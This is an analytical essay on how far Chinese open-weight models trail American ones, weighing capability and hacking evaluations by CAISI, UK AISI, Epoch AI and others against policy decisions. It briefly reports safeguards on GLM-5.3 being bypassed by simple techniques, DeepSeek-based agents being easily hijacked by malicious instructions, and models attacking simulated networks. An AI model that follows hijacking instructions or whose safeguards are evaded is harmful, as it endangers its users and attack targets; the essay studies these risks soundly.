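The clearest account of a delayed result comes from the Just Security article, written by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department. The official saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. CAISI didn't release its first public report on DeepSeek until the end of September.

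This is one person's recollection, and that person blames indecision rather than a wish to hide a good Chinese result. But a long delay can distort a comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so CAISI could compare R1 with a model that hadn't existed when R1 came out. In the December table, GPT-5 leads R1 by 14 points on GPQA's science questions and by 38 on SWE-Bench Verified. A report in February would have had to use older American models, and the gap would probably have been smaller. The September report also covered DeepSeek's newer V3.1, which made the comparison fairer to the company.

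The other case is the set of measures of Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI included in its first DeepSeek report. In December 2025 CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The score is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so readers can't compare these scores with the earlier ones.

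The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such measure. Khanna cites press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing this information, although studying the subject is one of its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Officials are free to withhold results under the plan. CAISI may have run the tests and withheld the scores, which would be selective publication, or it may have stopped running them.

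This omission doesn't look like an attempt to flatter America, because the earlier scores had embarrassed Chinese developers. But it leaves a factual dispute open. The Just Security article says that CAISI has found each new Chinese model more closely aligned with the party than the last, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI's December page doesn't support that. It reports that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the older DeepSeek R1-0528, and relatively uncensored in the other three languages. Scores for the 2026 models could settle the dispute.

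Other measures have also varied between reports. CAISI compared costs in September 2025, when an American model was cheaper, and in May 2026, when V4 Pro was cheaper on most tests. The GLM-5.2 report has no cost comparison. CAISI had also left costs out in December 2025, when its last published comparison favoured America. That is a reason to doubt that officials dropped the measure later because it had begun to favour China. Both 2025 reports counted downloads, but the GLM-5.2 report doesn't, even though the mandate covers the adoption of foreign systems.

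What gets published depends most consistently on a model's nationality. Since June 2025, every evaluation of a particular model on NIST's list has been of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. CAISI also tests American models under agreements with their developers, but it hasn't published separate reports on them, so its readers learn far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

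### The defence of CAISI

There are real security reasons for withholding some results. The Wall Street Journal's sources linked the June order to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Fasano and colleagues found, for example, that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. If a report identifies the best open-weight model for hacking, defenders learn of the threat, but criminals also learn which model to download. That risk could justify delaying a report or removing details from it, but it can't explain the absence of censorship scores, prices or download counts, which are of no use to a hacker.

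There is also good reason to trust the numbers CAISI does publish. Its report on GLM-5.2 sets out the methods and margins of error over 21 pages. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the public tests, so CAISI would be foolish to risk inventing scores.

CAISI also publishes findings that credit Chinese developers. It called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, a comparison that includes American models.

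The technical staff are another point in its favour. According to Transformer, many people consider them among the strongest in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Two sources told Transformer that testing and research had continued as before. But the June order showed that the scientists who run the tests don't make the final decision on publication. Their skill is a reason to believe a published score, but it is little evidence about what remains unpublished.

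Lack of money may explain some of the gaps, since a small office can't run every test on every model. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would raise the budget to $20 million and write CAISI's duties into law. That would make the centre harder to sideline, but a legal duty to test models doesn't by itself require anyone to publish the results.

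A public register would address the selection problem more directly. CAISI could list each evaluation and its planned measures when the work began, and later mark any result that officials withheld. Readers would then know how much was missing without learning anything useful for an attack. The existence of some tests may itself be secret, but that is hardly true for tests of a Chinese model that anyone can download.

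### UK AISI's position

UK AISI is larger than CAISI and has more influence in its own government. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Neither body has direct regulatory powers, but UK AISI informs British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the US government restricted them, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision.

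Britain is also not one of the two countries compared, so a British minister has less to gain than Lutnick from announcing that American models lead, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

UK AISI is not independent of politics. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The institute also relies on American companies for access to their closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic list weaknesses that UK AISI found in their models, but in documents they write themselves.

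UK AISI has also been selective. According to Just Security, the institute's published work covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a separate assessment. In July 2026 the institute published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking. It reported that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but the earlier figure came from internal evaluations that it had not published at the time, so for much of 2025 the public had to rely on estimates from others.

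## Whether independent comparisons agree

Other testers agree with CAISI that the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Their estimates of the lead range from about three months to more than seven, partly because they test different models on different kinds of work.

In July 2026 CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 separately for overall ability and for hacking. Epoch AI has used its Capabilities Index to compare Chinese models with American ones and, more recently, open-weight models with closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on a separate Epoch AI index for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) converts scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index into a lag in days.

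METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR applied this method to DeepSeek's models in 2025.

UK AISI's estimates cover only hacking. Its July analysis examined GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newest model with one of Anthropic's.

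| Tester | Newer model | Matched with | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | DeepSeek models, mid-2025 | Frontier models, late 2024 | Software tasks of varying length | Half a year or more |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to late 2025 | Best American models | General index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Best closed models | General index | 4 months on average |
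| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics | 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Best closed models | General index | 93 days |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
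| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Simulated network attacks | 4½ months |

UK AISI summarised its July results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but that range leaves out V4 Pro's worst result. On the simulated network attacks, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already below the frontier when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway lacks hacking skill or is poor at carrying out a long plan.

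METR's result is the oldest in the table. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited, so it measures some models late and skips others. In a forum comment from early 2026, louismegatron noted that the newer version of METR's dataset contained no Chinese models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

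louismegatron used METR's older data to argue that Chinese models could match the best Western ones if run twice, and still be cheaper. If the attempts are independent, a second one raises a 29 per cent chance of success to about 50 per cent. But a second run helps only on tasks that the model sometimes solves, and the user needs a way to tell which attempt succeeded.

### When the count begins

Some of the disagreement comes from how testers measure the lag in months. CAISI and UK AISI count from the older closed model's release to the newer open-weight model's release. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day, finds the last day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and counts the days since then. It then averages the results over the whole period.

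Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows the difference. Its score of 151.6 on Epoch AI's index falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro (150.3, released on 7 October 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). When it came out, K2.6 was almost six and a half months behind counting from GPT-5 Pro's release, but five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's, which moved the frontier past K2.6's score. By 28 May, when Epoch AI's period ended, the second count would have grown to more than six months without any change in either model.

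Epoch AI's test for catching up is also generous to open-weight models. It redraws the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model beats the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

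Measuring the gap in points gives a third estimate of the lag. Open-weight models trailed by eight points on average, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals almost seven months of progress. The same index can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months. Much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's six could come from how they count the lag.

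Raschka's 93-day figure is similarly ambiguous. It describes the lag as of 3 December, 40 days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the count runs to 3 December, the lag at release was only 53 days.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The sharpest disagreement concerned Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released the model, and reported that, besides its win in front-end coding, K3 had ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text comparison. Until then, American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months.

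Even Moonshot's own results showed K3 slightly behind the frontier. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in the company's announcement. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3 came third, after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of K3's hacking ability. They found that K3 performed significantly below the leading American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the ExploitBench scores, including the American average.

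| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The flaws in ExploitBench come from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score measures progress through stages, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 earned all of its 32.2 per cent on the earlier stages and scored zero out of 41 on the last. It probably cannot reach that last stage on most of these flaws, since a model that did so 7 per cent of the time would have only a 5 per cent chance of scoring zero.

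K3 got further than GLM-5.2 in the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded from that one success that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access. They also warned that the simulated network had a built-in attack path and no penalty for setting off alarms.

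The 44-point gap on ExploitBench can't be converted into months, because neither Shen nor the joint report names the American models that were averaged. The best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier was Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent, which is below the American average, so the average must include newer models or come from different test conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent in the CAISI report, about eight points above K3. K3 could therefore be described as far behind the leaders or as fairly close to GPT-5.5, an American model from April.

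Tests by Irregular, a private company, support the joint finding. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions but had no verified successes on Irregular's harder set, FrontierCyber.

K3's general scores were therefore better than its hacking scores. CAISI had found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Neither result is enough to conclude that Chinese AI in general is weak or strong at hacking.

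The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such work. This fits the scores, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training K3 for hacking. The explanation also assumes that Claude's answers contributed much of K3's ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

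Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 24 October and its weights in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI still found the model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones, and called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports the results for each network.

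| Network | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network, starting from inside | 3 of 10 attempts completed; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 completed; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | A similar network, starting from outside without a password | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | A network with no known way in | 0 of 12 completed | 0 of 12 completed |

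With so few attempts, the two models' true success rates could still differ. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and two in ten with a rate from 3 to 56 per cent. Zero Energy doesn't help distinguish the models because both failed every time. The evidence supports calling them comparable but not equal, and it doesn't establish that K3.1 Pro is better.

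UK AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Faisal reports a cost of about $42 for each successful run, which excludes the cost of failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, one success in ten attempts on Doing Life Advanced would cost about $420.

The networks had no human defenders and no response to alarms. The tests also didn't cover exploit development, in which K3 had done very badly. Moonshot may have improved K3.1 Pro at exploit development too, or may have weakened that skill while leaving its skill at long attacks intact. The December result therefore doesn't overturn the July finding on ExploitBench.

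It also doesn't mean that Moonshot had caught up with the American frontier. UK AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. By December, OpenAI had the GPT-6 Astra models, which solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so UK AISI concluded that the gap it had estimated in July had "broadly held".

### How quickly a figure ages

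CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days later. The six-month lag still held for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 was no longer the best Chinese model. On Epoch AI's index, K3 came close to GPT-5.5, which was only 12 weeks older. Quoting CAISI's six months in December as "China's lag" leaves out K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, as well as the newer American models.

A lag also grows between releases, and a strong release could shorten it immediately. K3.1 Pro was four and a half months behind Mythos 5 when it came out, but by the time UK AISI published its comparison, Mythos 5 was six months old. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals released nothing better for another two months, the best Chinese model would be matching an eight-month-old American one.

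Statements about what a model can't do have gone out of date faster than estimates of the lag. In July, UK AISI cautioned that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. Five months later, it reported that an open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos 5 on its new networks. According to Faisal, UK AISI now expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier during 2027. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, that would happen between April and July.

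### Shared data and methods

Several of these estimates share sources of error. Raschka relies on Artificial Analysis's scores, so agreement between the two would confirm nothing. Both of Epoch AI's general figures come from the same index. CAISI runs its tests with UK AISI's software and worked with UK AISI on Kimi K3.

The estimates of general ability also depend heavily on public benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, every estimate based mainly on public benchmarks understates the American lead, and adding more such estimates won't correct the error. According to Epoch AI, the estimates may also understate the lead because American laboratories sometimes keep their best models unreleased. Chinese companies may do the same, but outsiders have no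 scores for unreleased models from either side.

A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n estimates have errors of the same size, and r is the correlation between any two of those errors, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Nobody has measured r for these comparisons, but if it were 0.5, five estimates would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

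The testers also use similar scoring methods. Apart from Arena's votes, nearly all of these results come from tasks that a program can mark, such as producing a working exploit or a correct number. If Chinese models were much better or worse at work that needs human judgement to mark, most of the estimates would not show it.

The strongest independent confirmation is of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. UK AISI tested it on 70 of its own short tasks, and CAISI used different tests, including ExploitBench and its hacking challenges. Both found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with Opus 4.6, so the four-month figure is unlikely to have come from a peculiarity in one set of tasks. But both accessed the American models in similar ways, so an error in running Opus 4.6 could have affected both results.

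### Direction, size and trend

The testers agree most firmly that American models lead in overall ability and hacking. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. American models also came first in the hacking tests. Chinese models can still come first on particular tests, as K3 did in front-end coding.

The size of the lead is less certain. For models released between April and August 2026, most of the estimates fall between four and eight months. Differences of a month or two within that range are too small to interpret, since Epoch AI's average shifts by two months depending on which rule it uses. Larger differences usually have an identifiable cause. For example, V4 Pro was five months behind on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, more than seven on its network attacks and about eight in CAISI's overall rating, because the tests involved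 different kinds of work.

The estimates conflict on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and by four months in early 2026, which suggests a slight widening. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and then held roughly steady. CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months to six, but CAISI changed its tests in between.

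The extra month of lag that Epoch AI reported is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because its recent period lasted only 148 days. If the best open-weight model in that period had come out 30 days later, and the model it replaced was three months further behind, that one delay would have lengthened the average lag by about 18 days, more than half of the reported change.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful only for comparing models from a particular era. Every model from 2023 would have failed a test hard enough for today's agents, and the exam questions used in 2023 no longer distinguish between today's leading models. Statistical methods can put the old and new tests on one scale, but a four-month lag in answering exam questions still doesn't mean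 the same thing as a four-month lag in running a cyberattack.

UK AISI avoids part of this problem by keeping 70 older tasks in use to compare new models with earlier ones. Its finding that Chinese models have narrowed the gap in hacking since 2025 is therefore the best-supported claim about a trend, though it rests on only a few models. The December result comes from new networks, so it can't simply be added to that series. It is not well established that the gap in general ability has either widened or narrowed.

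## What each kind of policy decision needs from a comparison

An estimate that the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones isn't enough to decide whether to restrict chip sales, keep Chinese models out of government offices or make hospitals patch their software faster. Each decision depends on facts that the estimate doesn't include.

Part of the difficulty is the tests' construct validity, or how well they measure what they are supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks for it and score the answers, which undermine the claims people base on the scores.

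The word "hacking" covers several skills, which can confuse a policy debate. In June 2026, tests by Graphistry and Semgrep put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several hacking benchmarks. Both results may be right, because one of those benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures skill at building attacks rather than finding flaws.

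Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CNBC it was "highly alarming" that a Chinese model could match American ones in "certain" hacking tasks, in remarks that Slashdot reposted. He was probably referring to the first result. His statement is accurate because it includes the word "certain", which people drop first when they shorten the claim.

### Export controls

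To judge export controls on chips, officials need to know how much further behind China is because of them. This effect is the difference between today's lag and the lag China would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe that second lag, so the same measured lag is compatible with very different effects. The figures in the table's middle column are invented.

| Lag today | Lag without controls | Effect of the controls |
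|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 months | They added 6 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | None |
| 8 months | 10 months | They shortened the lag by 2 months, perhaps by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient |

The House Select Committee on China has used both a short lag and a long one to argue for tighter controls. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek put the American lead at about three months instead of the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. CyberScoop reports that the committee wanted the government to strengthen export controls while preparing for them to fail. In April 2026 the committee wrote that China's weakness in chip-making equipment results in "lagging model capabilities", and complained that gaps in policy and enforcement had kept the United States from fully using this advantage.

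These positions can be reconciled. A small lead may need more protection, and a larger one may suggest that the chip shortage is slowing Chinese developers. But if the committee would recommend tighter controls in either case, its argument must depend on something other than the size of the lead. Model scores also can't establish the cause given in the 2026 statement, since Chinese developers might trail for other reasons, such as having less money.

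At a committee hearing that month, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. That is a fair summary of the gap, but it can't be used to measure the effect of the controls, because Epoch AI's figures include no period before October 2022, when the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips.

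Critics of the controls can make the opposite mistake. A paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that China's open models let it "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", The News reports. China might be even closer with more chips, so this finding doesn't show that the constraints are unimportant.

White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips despite the controls, both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand, according to Just Security. If he is right, Kimi K3's strong results are poor evidence of what a Chinese company could do under effective controls.

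Comparing Chinese developers that lost access to chips at different times would give better evidence. Researchers could check whether those that lost access earlier released models less often or had to turn customers away. Checking for lost customers matters because a developer needs only enough hardware to run the test to get a benchmark score. A company short of chips might match an American model's score but be unable to serve a tenth as many users as the American company.

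### Restrictions on Chinese models

A government that wants to stop its companies or agencies from using a foreign model needs to know whether the model endangers its users. The relevant findings are absolute ones, such as how often an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in an email or whether the model writes insecure code.

The chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models in November 2026. Its 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In the foreword, the chairmen write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

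One of the chairmen's two pieces of evidence is an American developer's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had published such an analysis in September. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, which implies a lag of about four months for that skill. Barry's estimate, from a broader hacking index, was six to seven months. The chairmen are right that nobody should count on a six-month lag, but the evidence doesn't establish that the lag is always shorter.

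Their second piece of evidence is CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That finding compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so it doesn't show how far GLM-5.3 is from the American frontier.

Neither finding does much to support the proposed ban. GLM-5.3's hacking skill endangers the people it is used against, wherever the attacker lives. Stopping an American contractor from using the model for customer service wouldn't take it away from a criminal who has already downloaded it.

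The evidence on danger to users is mixed. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack but that GLM-5.2 was resistant to known attacks. NIST describes GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. These results support restrictions on particular models more than a ban on all Chinese models.

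Some restrictions don't depend on test results. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The department considered the risk unacceptable however well the software performed. Officials could reasonably make the same argument about a Chinese developer, because any test might miss a well-hidden backdoor. But they should then cite the laws that bind the developer as their reason, not benchmark scores.

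The argument from law is weaker for open-weight models than it was for Kaspersky. Antivirus software has privileged access to a customer's computer and receives constant updates from its maker. A company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending data to China, although any bias or hidden behaviour from training stays in the model.

### Government purchasing

An agency choosing a model needs to know how well the model does the agency's own work and what each finished task costs. In March 2026, CAISI (2026) announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. The agreement covers USAi, a platform where GSA says staff can explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". MeriTalk reports that CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks and also run hands-on tests.

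The announcement doesn't cite a benchmark result or name a model to buy. CAISI promises methods for evaluating performance and security in federal employees' actual work, which is the right approach for a buyer. A general ranking doesn't account for the agency's documents or the cost of its employees' time. That cost can reverse the choice between two models, for example if staff have to repeat a task until the model gets it right.

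| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Success rate | 60% | 80% |
| Cost per finished task, without checking | $0.83 | $2.50 |
| Cost per finished task, if a person spends $5 of working time checking each attempt | $9.17 | $8.75 |

A model that looks three times cheaper than another may not be once the agency buying it counts the time its staff spend checking the output. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini isn't enough to decide such a purchase, because it leaves out failed attempts and the buyer's labour.

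GSA says the partnership aims to help agencies "adopt AI faster", which is one reason for caution. The tests will be more useful if an agency can also use them to conclude that none of the models is good enough.

Buyers can't assume that a cloud company has already done this testing. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the assessment to the customer. Prices can also change. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. An agency can keep using a model version it has downloaded, but it has no guarantee of getting the next one on the same terms.

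### Safety rules

Rules on dangerous models should depend on whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into a company network without human help. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes this case for Chinese models. It argues that relative rankings breed "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". It recommends that the Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release.

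The reasoning is sound, but CNAS doesn't always follow it. It cites, for example, a finding that agents built on DeepSeek models are 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. This relative figure could mean 1.2 per cent of cases against 0.1 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5, and an official would respond very differently to each. CNAS also says that all three of the assessments published by June came weeks or months after the models. That overstates the delay for the third, on V4 Pro, which CAISI published a week after the model's release.

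In their joint report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI measured how far K3 was from the best American models and warned that it could attack weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. Lutnick publicised the gap, but the warning is more useful to a hospital with such a network, and it would be just as important if American models were twice as good.

A model far from the frontier can still do damage. The House chairmen describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

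After 72 hours, testers can conclude that a model is dangerous or that nobody knows yet, but they can't conclude that it is safe. A single success is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but failure is much harder to interpret. If K3's true success rate on the simulated network attack is one in ten, three attempts would all fail 73 per cent of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 5 per cent.

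Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Government testers could use such a delay to start work through the developer's online service before the weights are released, but they would have to keep their private tasks out of those early tests.

Officials can't choose a rule from a benchmark result alone, even when it clearly shows that a model is good at hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. A rule that denied everyone access to models that are good at hacking would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 for its defense.

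### Restricted and internal models

Each of these decisions also requires choosing which American models to count. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the restricted Mythos Preview at building attacks. Fable 5, which the public could use from 9 June, beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, so GLM-5.3 was at least two months behind publicly released models.

An attacker would see a third gap, because the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against the safeguarded Claude models that Fasano and colleagues tested. For someone unable to defeat the American safeguards, GLM-5.3 may have been the first available model this skilled, so its lag behind the American models would not matter to them.

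Developers also use models internally before they announce them, or never release them at all. If American companies hold their best models for *a* months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for *b* months, then

lag between the models each side has built = measured lag + a − b

If the measured lag is six months, and American companies hold models for four months before release (*a*) while Chinese companies hold theirs for one (*b*), the true lag is nine months. A military planner needs the true lag more than the measured one, but nobody outside the companies knows both *a* and *b*. The American government can learn something about *a*, because CAISI tests some American models before their release. It has no such access to unreleased Chinese models. If officials add what they know about *a* and treat *b* as zero, they will overestimate the lead.

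### Scores and national competitiveness

A country's strength in AI depends on computing power, price, skilled people, the number of users and what its industries do with the technology, as well as on how good its best model is. Officials often treat the best model's score as a measure of that strength, but a single ranking of models can't show where a country is strong and where it is weak. For example, the April 2026 report from the House Select Committee on China credits China with some of the world's best AI engineers, but says it can't make frontier chips at the scale or quality it needs.

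China may not be aiming mainly for top benchmark scores. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than reach artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people at every mental task. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly describes an emphasis on manufacturing productivity and industry-specific models. However, CNAS finds that the Chinese Communist Party considers advanced AI essential to military modernisation, which is a reason not to overstate this focus on practical use.

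*Two Loops* argues that China's cheap, open models spread quickly, and that their use in factories, logistics and robotics produces data for improving them. If this is correct, China could gain an economic advantage while its general models stay six months behind. But the benchmark suites that testers use to calculate the lag contain no factory work, so they can't confirm or refute the argument.

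Adoption figures also have faults. According to longform.social, *Two Loops* counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and found that Chinese laboratories made seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025. The leading American models aren't available to download, so they can't appear in that ranking. One company may also download a model many times, or download it and never use it. The figures are good evidence that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, but weak evidence about AI use as a whole.

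Price matters most when both countries' models are good enough for the job. Extending the American lead from six months to eight would matter little to a company that already finds a cheaper Chinese model adequate. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes a House investigation into whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

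### When a rough estimate is enough

Even when a decision depends on the lag, officials don't always need a precise figure. Suppose a new American model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the government wants the hospitals to fix them before an open-weight model can do the same. If repairs ordinarily take three months, they will be finished in time at any lag between four and eight months, so the testers' disagreement about the lag doesn't affect the decision.

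If repairs take six months, ordinary repairs will be in time if the lag is eight months but too late if it is four. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking, a range that includes six. Its midpoint is five and a half months, and a different set of tests could move the estimate above six. The evidence is therefore not good enough to show whether ordinary repairs will be in time.

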